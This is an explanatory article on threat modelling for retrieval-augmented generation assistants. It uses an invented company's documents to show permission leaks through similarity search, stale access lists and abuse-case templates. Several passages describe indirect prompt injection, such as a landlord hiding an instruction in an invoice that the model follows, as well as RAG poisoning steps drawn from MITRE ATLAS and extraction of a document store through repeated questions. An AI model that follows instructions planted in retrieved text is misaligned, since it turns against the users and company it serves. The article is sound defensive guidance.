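# Abuse cases for threat modelling of retrieval-augmented generation

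## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what an abuse case is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. Companies use RAG because a model on its own can draw only on its training. *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists three drawbacks: the model sometimes invents facts, it has probably never seen a company's private documents, and its knowledge stops at the date of its training. The fetched passages help with all three. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), nearly every enterprise deployment now uses RAG.

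A company's document store controls who may open each file. But a retrieval-augmented generation system copies text out of those files, makes it searchable and passes it to a model, so an answer can reveal the text to someone who isn't allowed to open the file. Designers look for such security problems through threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong with a system, preferably before building it. They can record what they find as abuse cases. An abuse case is a short account of how someone, by intent or accident, gets a harmful result from a system.

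### An invented company and its assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from six internal documents. Engineers, HR, finance and executives all use it.

| Document | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| D1 Onboarding guide | Everyone |
| D2 Notice that the offices close for a public holiday | Everyone |
| D3 Plan to close the Leeds office | Executives |
| D4 Invoice for the Leeds lease | Finance, executives |
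| D5 Salary bands | HR, executives |
| D6 Travel policy | Everyone |

Engineers may therefore read only D1, D2 and D6. The right-hand column is a simplified access control list (ACL), which records the people or groups that may read a document. Microsoft defines an ACL entry in its Azure AI Search documentation as a single user or group with a specific set of permissions, so D4 has two entries.

### One question, from document to answer

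An engineer in Leeds asks the assistant, "Is the Leeds office closed on Monday?" Monday is the public holiday, and the answer is in D2.

Before the engineer typed anything, the system had cut each document into chunks, the passages that it stores and retrieves. Jurafsky and Martin give 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) as an example chunk size. A small language model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts get nearby lists. The system stored the embeddings and chunks together in an index. It does this in advance to save money. A model that processes the question and a document together rates relevance more accurately, but it would have to process every document in the collection again for each question.

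When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares the result with the stored embeddings. The k most similar chunks, the top-k, go forward. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the whole process as two functions. The retriever R takes the question q and the collection D and returns the selected documents:

R(q, D) → D_q

The generator G, which is the language model, takes the question together with that selection and returns the answer y:

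y = G(q, D_q)

Neither function takes the user's identity as an input, so this basic form of RAG handles a query the same way whether it comes from an engineer or the chief executive.

Between retrieval and generation, the system pastes together the context, which is everything the model receives for one answer, including the instructions, the question and the retrieved chunks. This step is easy to overlook because it is so simple. In the layout that Jurafsky and Martin sketch, the passages follow one another, with a final instruction to answer the question from these texts. The layout does not distinguish public passages from confidential ones.

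Working systems add to this scheme. Some reorder the passages with a second, more accurate model, and others use the first results to search again. In agent-based RAG, the system chooses when to search and which collection to use, whereas the basic version runs one search for every question.

### What cosine similarity measures

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

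cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction. The score is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

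Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. In this simplified example, each document is one chunk, and its embedding has three numbers that represent closure, Leeds and everything else, in that order. The engineer's question has the embedding (4, 3, 0).

| Document | Invented embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| D2 Holiday notice | (12, 5, 0) | 0.97 |
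| D3 Leeds closure plan | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 |
| D4 Leeds lease invoice | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| D1 Onboarding guide | (3, 0, 4) | 0.48 |
| D5 Salary bands | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |
| D6 Travel policy | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

With k set to 2, the system adds both the notice and the closure plan to the model's context, so the model has the text of a plan to shut the office when it answers the engineer's question about a day off.

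D3's score is correct, since both D3 and the question concern the closing of an office in Leeds. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) explain that the goal is to find out whether a document meets the user's need, and that textual similarity only approximates this. Whether the engineer may read D3 depends on who the engineer is and what D3's ACL contains. The formula uses neither, so anyone who types the same words gets the same scores. A stricter cut-off would not help, because a threshold between 0.96 and 0.97 would hide D3 not only from this engineer but also from an executive who asked the same question and was allowed to read it.

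### Putting permission back into the search

Retrieval has to check permission as a separate condition. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) states that a top-k query for a role must return only embeddings that the role may read. Systems commonly enforce this either before or after the search. Pre-filtering restricts the search to chunks the asker may read, so the engineer's search covers D1, D2 and D6 and returns D2 and D1 as the top two. Post-filtering searches all chunks and then removes those the asker may not read, so the system finds D2 and D3, drops D3 and returns one chunk instead of two.

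That missing chunk is an example of a known weakness of post-filtering. The system can end up searching mostly through material the asker isn't allowed to see, and it misses relevant permitted documents unless it fetches many more candidates than it needs. A separate index for each role avoids this but takes more storage. With four roles, the company would store four copies of D1, D2 and D6.

Security is another reason to be cautious about post-filtering. Darapaneni and colleagues rate it as insufficient on its own for regulated data, because the store has already released the forbidden chunk and only one filter keeps it from the model. In their simulation of layered defences, checks on the wording of questions and answers stop no unauthorised retrieval, while document-level access control cuts it to 2 per cent. They chose those rates themselves, so the simulation illustrates their argument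 but is not evidence for it. The argument is still sound, because a check on wording cannot catch the Monday question, which is worded innocently.

Both kinds of filter need the ACL at search time, but the ACL is kept in the document store. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes an architecture that copies each document's permissions from SharePoint, the company's document storage product, into index fields when the document is added, then filters on those fields at query time. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a service that takes the asker's email address and works out the person's groups from data it collected earlier. Both designs rely on copied data, which can be stale or incomplete. For example, Microsoft supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and warns that the search may not enforce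 entries beyond that limit.

### Threat modelling in four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduces the practice to four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he asks people to keep his wording because rephrasing tends to narrow the questions.

- "What are we working on?" For the assistant, the answer is a sketch of the pipeline above. He prefers "working on" to "building" because a team can then look at the part it is changing now, without reopening the whole system.
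- "What can go wrong?" An engineer learns of the Leeds closure from a question about a holiday. The plain phrasing lets people contribute who have no security vocabulary.
- "What are we going to do about it?" The company could pre-filter the search, or leave D3 out of the index. It could also accept the risk, or transfer it to someone else.
- "Did we do a good job?" This covers both whether the exercise found and fixed problems and whether it was worth the time.

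The best-known aid to answering the second question is STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiation (someone can deny an action and nobody can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft article, introduced the list. One of its examples of information disclosure is a server that returns data without an access check, so the client can get anything the server can reach. A RAG service does the same if it indexes every file under its own account and doesn't filter what it retrieves.

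STRIDE still applies to a system that contains a language model. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) adds eight prompts for thinking about the model itself, and several organisations publish longer catalogues of risks. Engineers still have to translate these abstract categories into threats to a particular design, which *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models* (Elsharef, Zeng and Gu) identifies as a main obstacle. The paper cites a study in which one threat model took 45 hours even in the best case. For example, "information disclosure" would be a correct entry on an assistant's review form, but it wouldn't tell a tester which question to try. Worked cases that a team can reuse from one system to the next save some of this labour.

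### Abuse cases and misuse cases

In the 1990s many software developers wrote use cases, plain descriptions of one complete interaction between a system and someone outside it, such as a customer withdrawing cash from a machine. McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, adapted use cases for developers who had to build security features but were not security specialists. They define an abuse case as a complete interaction that harms the system, one of the people or systems interacting with it, or someone with a stake in it.

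Their definition of "harm" is strict. An interaction that reveals a secret key to the wrong person does not count until someone uses the key to read a message or change a record. By that standard, D3's arrival in the engineer's context is only a step towards harm, and the abuse case is complete when the answer tells the engineer about the plan. A defender will want to stop the chunk earlier, but under this definition the writer of the case must state who is harmed and how. Here, the harm is that staff in Leeds learn from a chatbot that the company plans to close their office, before anyone has decided how to tell them.

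McDermott and Fox also ask for the smallest abuse of privilege that would do the harm, because anyone with total control of a machine can do anything and readers learn nothing from a case that assumes such control. The smallest privilege in the Leeds case is an ordinary staff account. McDermott and Fox describe the person behind the abuse by resources, skills and objectives. In their example of a teaching laboratory on the internet, a "Script Kiddie" has borrowed tools and about 24 hours, while a "Nazgul" works for an organisation and may spend 90 days. One abuse case covers a family of interactions because nobody knows beforehand where the flaws will be. The Monday question and "What's happening with the Leeds office?" can belong to the same abuse case.

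Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl first proposed the closely related misuse case in 2000. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* defines it as the inverse of a use case, a function that the system should not allow. Their main contribution is a written template, with fields for preconditions, the worst outcome, the points at which the system could prevent or detect the misuse, and a profile of the misuser. Sindre and Opdahl also observe that much misuse uses a system's normal functions and that some of it is accidental, and both points apply especially well to RAG. Their later paper, *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (2008), reviews extensions of the method beyond security.

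Van Deursen and Cannegieter, writing in *Requirements Engineering Magazine*, distinguish "abuse" by outsiders from "misuse" by legitimate users. This distinction is of little use for an internal assistant, where almost everyone who could do harm has an account, so "abuse case" can cover both.

An abuse case is easily confused with its neighbours. The Leeds example separates them.

| Term | What it is | In the Leeds example |
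|---|---|---|
| Threat category | A broad kind of harm | Information disclosure |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that makes the harm possible | The search covers all six documents and applies no permission filter |
| Abuse case | An account of who does what and what harm follows | An engineer asks about Monday and learns of the closure plan |
| Test | A procedure with a pass or a fail | Put a harmless unique marker (a canary) in D3, ask the question from an engineer's account, and fail the system if the marker appears |

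An abuse case still applies when the vulnerability changes, as when the company adds a filter but the index later holds an outdated ACL. A single case can also produce dozens of tests. McDermott and Fox use abuse cases at each stage of a project, starting with customers, to agree on what the system must prevent. In design, engineers argue that the abuse cannot happen. In testing, people with the skills and resources the abuse case describes try to carry it out. McDermott and Fox say their abuse cases are deliberately incomplete and somewhat ambiguous, and do not replace formal proof where a system needs it.

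### What changes when a model writes the answer

All of that thinking assumed software that does the same thing each time, so a reviewer could trace an input to its output and know what the software would do. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, starts from the fact that the same input to a generative model can produce different outputs. Reviewers therefore have to consider ranges of behaviour, including outcomes that are rare and severe. With D3 in the context, one run may say only that the office is closed for the holiday, while another may add that it will soon close for good. A system that leaks on one run in fifty will pass a single test 98 per cent of the time.

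Some stages of the pipeline vary more than others, though, and a designer can make use of this. If the index, the ACLs and the question stay the same, so do the cosines above. Large systems use approximate searches that may miss a close neighbour, but a permission filter is still a yes-or-no check on each chunk. A tester can therefore establish whether D3 reached the context, but can only measure how often the model reveals it. Agent-based RAG blurs this distinction somewhat because the model's output helps determine what the system searches for, but the filter should work for any search.

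Microsoft names two further changes. The first is that models tend to follow instructions and receive instructions and data in one stream of text, so a sentence inside a retrieved document can act as a command. This allows indirect prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in content that the model later reads and may follow. The second is that tools and memory let a failure spread beyond the answer into actions and later conversations. Microsoft concludes that prompt assembly should be treated as a security boundary in its own right. In a RAG system, prompt assembly is the pasting step, which puts D2 and D3 side by side.

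Accidents also need more attention than a security review usually gives them. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat already included any harmful event, "malicious or otherwise", but people still tend to start from an attacker. Microsoft's guidance lists common accidents in which people overestimate the system's ability, apply its answers outside their intended setting, assume safeguards that do not exist, or accept mistakes that are hard to spot. Microsoft's shorter design pattern, *Complete AI threat modeling*, also mentions overreliance, but tells teams to map misuse scenarios "based on adversarial intent". A team that followed this instruction strictly would miss the Monday question, because the engineer has no hostile objective. The engineer also needs no skill, and monitoring for suspicious behaviour would find none.

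Some risk will remain after all the controls are in place, which Microsoft treats as an expected property of systems whose output varies. It ranks risks by impact before likelihood, because a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day in a system used on a massive scale. It also asks designers to limit the damage from a failure instead of counting on perfect behaviour. For the Leeds plan, that means keeping D3's chunk out of the engineer's context. An instruction not to reveal confidential plans may work on most runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will leave text already in the context out of its answer.

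## Mapping the system and writing library entries

The search for the Monday question exposed the Leeds plan, but the problem began earlier, when the software copied D3 into the index. A team looking for abuse cases therefore needs a map of the system that follows the text from the document store to the answer.

### Drawing the data flow

The usual way to map a system is a data-flow diagram, which has boxes for the parts of the system, arrows for the data moving between them, and lines called trust boundaries where data passes between parts that different people control. Shostack starts from such a diagram in the PHANTOM-B white paper and finds that it needs no new symbols for language models. He also recalls a student who judged a model-drawn diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries. In RAG, those boundaries are the main reason to draw the diagram, because the same text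 passes through places with very different readers.

A team can draw the map in five steps.

1. Draw every place where text comes to rest, such as the document store, the index, the chat history and the logs, and every arrow between them.
2. Beside each place, write who can read it and who can put text into it.
3. Mark a boundary wherever either list changes along an arrow, and wherever texts with different readers end up together.
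4. Beside each arrow, write whose permissions the software uses to fetch the data.
5. List the assets, meaning whatever someone could want to read, alter or find out.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the path into six stages, which serve well as a first set of boxes. For the invented company the map comes out like this:

| Stage | What happens | Whose permissions apply | What meets there |
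|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The store holds D1 to D6 | Each employee's own | Staff documents and an invoice that the Leeds landlord wrote |
| Ingestion and indexing | Software copies, cuts and embeds the text | The indexing account's, which can read all six | Executives' text and everyone's text |
| Retrieval | The search ranks chunks against the question | The asker's if there is a filter, otherwise the search service's | An engineer's question and executives' text |
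| Context assembly | Software pastes the chunks together | Nobody's | The company's instructions, the asker's words and the landlord's words |
| Generation | The model writes an answer | Nobody's | The same texts |
| Response | The asker sees the answer and the system logs it | Those of whoever can open the chat or the log | Restricted text and the readers of the log |

The third column deserves the most time. An employee opens a file with her own permissions, but the indexing account opens all six files with its own, so any later check has to reconstruct what the employee was allowed to see. A login page on the assistant does not help. The security company Wiz explains in its *OWASP LLM top 10* that access controls in the chat interface do not carry over to the retriever.

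Step 3 has a simple rule behind it. When a system combines several documents, the only people who may safely read the result are those who may read every one of them:

readers(context) = ACL(d₁) ∩ ACL(d₂) ∩ … ∩ ACL(dₖ)

D2 is open to everyone and D3 only to executives, so only executives should see a context that contains both. The same is true of a context that combines D4 (finance and executives) with D5 (HR and executives), because only executives may read both. The rule is strict, since an answer may draw on just one of the chunks, but it gives the designer a safe default. It also applies to the log, because if the company's support engineers can read every stored conversation, they can read what the assistant told the executives about Leeds.

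The list of assets should go beyond the six files. Even a document's existence can be a secret. In an example from Arzanipour and colleagues, someone questions a medical assistant to learn whether a named patient's diagnosis is in the index. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the 2026 edition of the OWASP list counts retrieved chunks, logs, embeddings, reasoning traces and response times among the channels through which data can leak. Respan sells security testing for AI agents, so it has a reason to favour long lists, but each of these items is a place on the map that someone other than the asker may be able to read.

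### Who can read, write and observe

After mapping the system, the team needs to add adversaries to the map. Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by their access to the model and their prior knowledge. A black-box adversary can only send questions and read answers, while a white-box adversary can inspect some or all of the retriever's weights, the document embeddings and the generator's parameters. A "normal" adversary has no prior knowledge, and an "informed" one already knows part of the document collection or of the model's training data.

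Combining the two gives four types. The Unaware Observer has neither access to the internals nor prior knowledge, and is the weakest. The Aware Observer knows some of the data but sees only answers. The Unaware Insider can inspect the internals but doesn't know the data, and the Aware Insider has both advantages. "Insider" here refers to the inside of the model, so an ordinary employee who chats with the assistant is an Observer. Arzanipour and colleagues class the typical attempt to extract text as an Observer's attack, so it needs no special access.

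They also define three attacks formally, using the retriever R, question q, collection D and answer y from the earlier pipeline description.

- In document-level membership inference, a referee flips a coin and picks a document d* either from inside D or from outside it. The adversary sees the question, the answer and d*, and guesses which. The system protects membership if no adversary with realistic computing power does noticeably better than half right.
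- In a leakage attack, some sensitive text s, from a set S, appears in the answer: s ⊆ y.
- In data poisoning, the adversary adds documents D_poi to the collection, making it D′, and succeeds if a trigger question q* retrieves one: R(q*, D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅.

These are useful because each ends in a condition that a tester can check. The leakage condition fits a company assistant badly, though. S is the same for everybody, so an executive who receives a sentence of D3 counts as a leak. An engineer who receives an accurate paraphrase of it does not. Arzanipour and colleagues partly repair the second problem by also measuring how similar the answer is to the retrieved text. The first needs a different set for each user. If S_u is everything that user u may not read, a permission failure has the same form as their poisoning condition:

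R(q, D) ∩ S_u ≠ ∅

For the engineer, S_u is {D3, D4, D5}. The Monday question meets the condition as soon as the search returns D3, regardless of what the model then writes.

The four types also do not separate people who can add documents from people who can't, although poisoning depends on that ability, and they leave out people who mean no harm. A library can cover both gaps by describing each actor by what the person can read, write and observe.

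| Actor | Can read | Can write | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental user: the engineer who asks about Monday | D1, D2, D6 | Nothing the assistant indexes | One answer |
| Curious employee: an engineer who has heard a rumour about Leeds | D1, D2, D6 | Nothing the assistant indexes | Many answers, refusals and source titles |
| Supplier: the Leeds landlord | None of the six, apart from the invoice he sent | The text of D4 | Probably nothing |
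| Thief using an employee's login session | Whatever the employee can | Whatever the employee can | The employee's answers and old chats |
| Index administrator | Every chunk and embedding | Every chunk and embedding | Everyone's questions |

The curious employee is an Aware Observer who has a legitimate account and may not think she is doing anything wrong. Her advantage over the accidental user is persistence, because she can ask the same question ten ways and compare the replies. A refusal can also help her, because if the system tells her that a document is confidential, she learns that it exists.

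The landlord shows why "write" needs its own column. He has no account and never sees an answer, but his words reach the model whenever the search returns D4. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, mentions invoices as one way to deliver planted instructions. It also describes attackers who use stolen session cookies to enter retrieval tools as their victims. On the map, such an attacker looks the same as the employee, so a permission filter can only limit the damage to the documents that employee can open.

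### Where entries can come from

Published catalogues already cover much of what goes wrong, so a team need not invent every case from its map and its actors. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In the 2025 edition, the category closest to RAG is *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. It covers unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, the recovery of text from embeddings, poisoned data, and unwanted changes in the model's manner. In one scenario, a query from one group retrieves another group's embeddings. OWASP's remedy is a "permission-aware vector database".

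OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on August 3. The risks are broadly the same, but nearly all their numbers have changed. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from a company that sells application security tools, lists Vector and Embedding Weaknesses ninth, with its scope unchanged. LLM08 now means Hidden Context Exposure, a broader version of the former System Prompt Leakage. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept the top two places. A library that cites "LLM08" without a year will send readers to the wrong risk, so the edition belongs in the reference.

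The new edition also changed how OWASP ranks the risks. Earlier lists were based on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, according to a ReversingLabs interview with the project's founder, Steve Wilson, the team also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to read the records, of which 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, so that a single noisy year could move an entry without overturning the practitioners' judgement.

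The most useful disagreement between the two measures was over prompt injection, which voters ranked first but which would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. The OWASP team, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the low count is not enough to confirm it, because databases built for software flaws may be poor at recording manipulated models. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote and high in the incident counts.

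Accidental disclosure by an internal assistant probably leaves few public traces, because nobody files a public vulnerability report when an employee's routine question returns confidential information. A team should therefore not take the absence of such incidents from the corpus as a sign that they are rare.

ATLAS is more detailed than OWASP's list. Its July 2026 version sorts techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as collecting data or getting it out of the network. Each technique has an identifier and a maturity rating, such as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. "Data from AI Services" (AML.T0085) covers assistants that can reach data their users can't, the general form of the Leeds vulnerability. "RAG Credential Harvesting" (AML.T0082) covers passwords accidentally included in indexed documents. MITRE rates both Demonstrated.

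For planted documents, MITRE ATLAS provides something close to a sequence of steps, which a case writer can use almost unchanged. The attacker finds out which sources the system indexes (*Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*), writes text that a chosen question will retrieve (*Retrieval Content Crafting*) and gets it into an indexed location (*RAG Poisoning*). But ATLAS techniques start from an adversary, so there is no obvious place for a user who causes harm by accident.

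PHANTOM-B is looser, and Shostack warns that a specific threat may not fit neatly under any of its eight prompts. The prompts are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases, and none is about retrieval. The closest is a question he attaches to the list about whether the team controls what data the model can access and where that data can go. He leaves out security controls because they change faster than threats do. He rates PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and use, OWASP's list as somewhat more work to apply, and ATLAS as hard to learn and use. PHANTOM-B is his own tool, but the ordering matches the length of the three resources.

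Research surveys supply the attack methods. Xu and colleagues narrowed 17,256 search records to 135 works, using a language model for screening and experts for the final selection. They label each attack by where it enters the pipeline, which security property it violates (integrity, availability or confidentiality) and whether it aims at a known target or at whatever it can affect. Of the 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 are about planting material before retrieval and 16 are about extracting private knowledge. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers are mainly about protecting the knowledge base.

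Those counts reflect what researchers find worth publishing. If a company filled its library in the same proportions, about two-thirds of the entries would cover poisoned documents. There might be none on outdated permissions, which take no ingenuity to exploit and so give researchers little to write about.

The Monday question shows how far each catalogue goes. The placements below are judgements, and another reader might move one or two of them.

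| Catalogue | Where the Monday question fits | What a tester still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 and 2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02 in both) and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08:2025, LLM09:2026) | The account, the question and the document |
| MITRE's ATLAS | RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | An actor without hostile intent |
| Shostack's PHANTOM-B | Missing security engineering | Anything about search or permissions |
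| Xu and colleagues | Private knowledge extraction, confidentiality | A target, since the engineer has none |

### The entry format

A library entry fills those gaps in a fixed order, so a reviewer who has read one entry knows where to look in the others. The format has 11 fields.

| Field | What the writer puts there |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A group letter, a number and a short title, which never change |
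| Preconditions | What must be true of the system for the case to apply |
| Actor and permissions | Who the person is, and what that person can read, write and observe |
| Trigger | The question, upload or event that starts it |
| Path through the pipeline | Each stage the text passes through, with the point of failure |
| Harm | Who suffers, and how |
| Controls | What prevents, limits or detects the case |
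| Test | A procedure with a stated pass or fail |
| Evidence | What supports the case: an incident, an experiment or reasoning from the design |
| Owner | The team that must act if the test fails |
| Review date | When someone next checks the entry, and what would bring that forward |

An entry is reusable mainly because of its preconditions. A reviewer of a new assistant reads them first, and if the system keeps no copies of permissions, she can skip every case about stale copies. Preconditions should describe designs rather than products, because "copies ACLs into the index" will still make sense after the company changes supplier.

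The writer has to use the evidence field to distinguish between a real leak, a laboratory attack on a small collection and an argument from a diagram. Any of these can justify an entry, but they justify different levels of spending. ATLAS's ratings are one model for making the distinction. Reasoning alone is acceptable if the writer labels it, because a team that waits for a published incident may be the first to suffer one.

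The owner should be a team that can change whatever failed. For many of these cases that is the people who run the index, and for some it is the author of a document. A security team that can only ask them to make changes is a poor choice. Incidents and new versions of the pipeline will also force changes before the review date.

### How narrow an entry should be

An entry is narrow enough when one team can fix the problem it describes and a test can show whether the fix worked. It is too narrow if rewording the question would require a new entry.

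Consider a draft that reads, "An employee gets confidential information from the assistant." Everyone will agree that this is bad. But its controls field would have to hold nearly every safeguard the company owns, and no single test could pass it. At least four different failures fit the description:

- An HR officer moves to engineering, and the index still treats her as HR. The people who run the index must refresh its copy of the permissions.
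- An engineer asks about Monday, and a search with no permission filter returns D3. The same people must add a filter.
- Someone in HR makes D5 readable by everyone by mistake, and the assistant correctly applies the permission it finds. HR must correct the file, and no filter in the index would have helped. This is oversharing, in which permissions let more people read a document than its owner intends.
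- The landlord hides an instruction in D4, and the model follows it when a finance officer asks about the lease. The people who accept documents into the index need a check on outside text, and the assistant's designers must limit what a misled model can do.

Each could leak the same sentence, which is why the broad draft looked like one case. The first two involve the same team but need separate entries, because the company could add a working filter and still feed it outdated permissions.

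By contrast, "A former HR officer asks about pay for grade 4" and "A former HR officer asks about pay for grade 5" are two tests of one case. The next pair is harder to classify. The company might remove the officer from the HR group, or it might instead remove HR from D5's ACL, and each change makes a different copy stale. One team maintains both copies here, so one entry with two tests is enough. If a separate identity team managed group membership, it would make sense to split the entry.

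### The five groups

The library holds 15 cases in five groups. Each case's letter shows where the failure lies, so a reviewer with little time can start with the groups that apply to the system under review.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| A | Similarity search brings a restricted chunk to someone who may not read it | The Monday question returns D3 |
| B | A vague or indirect question reaches restricted content | "Is anything changing for my team this year?" |
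| C | Every document is one the user may read, and the answer still does harm | D5 is open to everyone by mistake |
| D | Someone has written or altered a document to affect answers | The landlord hides an instruction in D4 |
| E | Someone copies or reconstructs the document store | A user extracts the collection through thousands of questions |

The categories can overlap. For instance, someone may plant an instruction (D) to copy the store (E). The writer files such an entry under the earliest failure on the map, since that is the first place where a control could have stopped the attack.

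### Case A1, revoked access

A1 concerns a person who loses access to a document at the source and keeps it in the index. A permission check compares two lists, the groups that a person belongs to, G(u), and the groups that may read a document, ACL(d), and lets the person through if they share a member. When the system works from copies of those lists, G′ and ACL′, the case occurs whenever

G′(u) ∩ ACL′(d) ≠ ∅ but G(u) ∩ ACL(d) = ∅

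Suppose an HR officer moves to engineering. At 09:00 on her first day there, an administrator removes her from the HR group, so G(u) becomes {engineering}. The assistant refreshes its copy every night at 02:00, so G′(u) remains {HR} for 17 hours. That afternoon she asks, "What would I earn at the next grade?" The filter compares {HR} with D5's list of HR and executives, finds a match and lets the salary bands through.

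During A1, the filter runs and the log records a permitted reader with a valid account asking a reasonable question. A1 is therefore harder to notice than a missing filter, which any tester with an engineer's account could find in a minute.

If the refresh runs every T hours, takes p hours to finish, and people lose access at random times, the delay averages T/2 + p hours and is at most T + p. Without p, the average is 12 hours for a nightly refresh and 30 minutes for an hourly one. These figures don't hold if the software copies an ACL only when the document's text changes. In that case, if the company removes HR from D5's ACL, the old list stays in the index until somebody edits the salary bands, which could take a year.

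Showing the officer D5 can do harm even though she was allowed to read it last week, because she may never have opened it. Someone with permission to read a thousand HR files is unlikely to know everything in them, but the assistant searches all thousand for the passage that answers her question. Her earlier permission is also less reassuring if the company withdrew it because of a dispute.

Faster refreshes shorten the window but don't close it. To close it, the system can take the top-k chunks that pass the copied permissions and check with the document store whether this person may open each file now, before it builds the context. With k set to 2, that adds two checks per question. These checks slow the answer and make the assistant depend on the store being available. If the store doesn't respond, the system should drop the chunk. Neither control affects answers the assistant has already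 given, so the company also has to decide what happens to her old chats and to any cached answers the system reuses for similar questions.

The evidence for A1 is an inference from designs that rely on copied permissions, such as the Microsoft and AWS ones described earlier. OWASP's 2025 entry supports the general category by listing "misaligned access controls" as a cause of leakage, but none of its scenarios include a revocation. This is enough to justify a low-effort test and a modest control, and testing the company's own system will provide better evidence than the inference or the OWASP entry.

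| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A1, Revoked access persists in the index |
| Preconditions | The system checks copied ACLs or copied group memberships at search time |
| Actor and permissions | A former HR officer, now an engineer. She may read D1, D2 and D6, cannot write to the index, and sees only her own answers. She needs no skill and no hostile intent |
| Trigger | She asks, "What would I earn at the next grade?" after losing access and before the copy changes |
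| Path through the pipeline | An administrator removes her from HR; the copy still lists her there (point of failure); the filter admits D5; D5 enters the context; the model answers from it |
| Harm | An engineer learns confidential salary bands and can use them in her own pay talks or pass them on. HR loses control over who knows them |
| Controls | Prevent: check the top-k chunks against the document store before building the context. Limit: send every removal to the index within 15 minutes, and clear cached answers. Detect: compare the copies with the store daily and report any reader the store would refuse |
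| Test | Put a canary in a dummy document that only HR may read. Add a test account to HR, ask for the canary's topic, and confirm that the chunk reaches the context. Remove the account and ask again at once and after 15 minutes. Fail if the chunk reaches the context either time, or if the search still returns it after 15 minutes. Restore the account, then repeat by removing HR from the document's ACL |
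| Evidence | Reasoning from the design. OWASP LLM08:2025 (LLM09:2026) supports the category |
| Owner | The team that runs the index |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the way the system copies permissions changes |

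## Cross-document leakage through embedding similarity

In A1 the permission filter ran but used an outdated list. In the other group A cases, the search has no permission check, or the check comes too late in the pipeline. A restricted chunk then reaches an ordinary user because its text resembles the question.

### One question, three sets of results

An engineer in Leeds has two recruits starting next week and asks the assistant, "Which office do new starters in Leeds report to?" The answer is in D1, the onboarding guide, which everyone is allowed to read.

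Suppose the company has switched to an embedding model whose three numbers represent offices, money, and people joining, moving or leaving. The model scales every embedding to length 1, as many do, so the bottom of the cosine fraction is always 1 and the score is simply the dot product. The question has the embedding q = (0.8, 0, 0.6). For D3, the plan to close the Leeds office, the sum is:

cos(q, D3) = (0.8 × 0.6) + (0 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96

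| Document | Invented embedding | Cosine with the question | May the engineer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 Leeds closure plan | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.96 | No |
| D2 Holiday notice | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | Yes |
| D4 Leeds lease invoice | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | No |
| D1 Onboarding guide | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | Yes |
| D6 Travel policy | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.224 | Yes |
| D5 Salary bands | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | No |

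With k set to 3 and no filter, the model receives D3, D2 and D4. The engineer is not allowed to open D3 or D4, and these two documents push the onboarding guide, which answers the question, down to fourth place, so the model does not receive it. Leaving out the filter therefore makes the assistant less useful as well as less safe.

Post-filtering starts from the same three results and removes D3 and D4. Only the holiday notice remains, so the model has nothing to answer from. Pre-filtering ranks only D1, D2 and D6 and returns D2 (0.80), D1 (0.48) and D6 (0.224). The travel policy doesn't help, but the onboarding guide is now in the context, so the engineer gets her answer.

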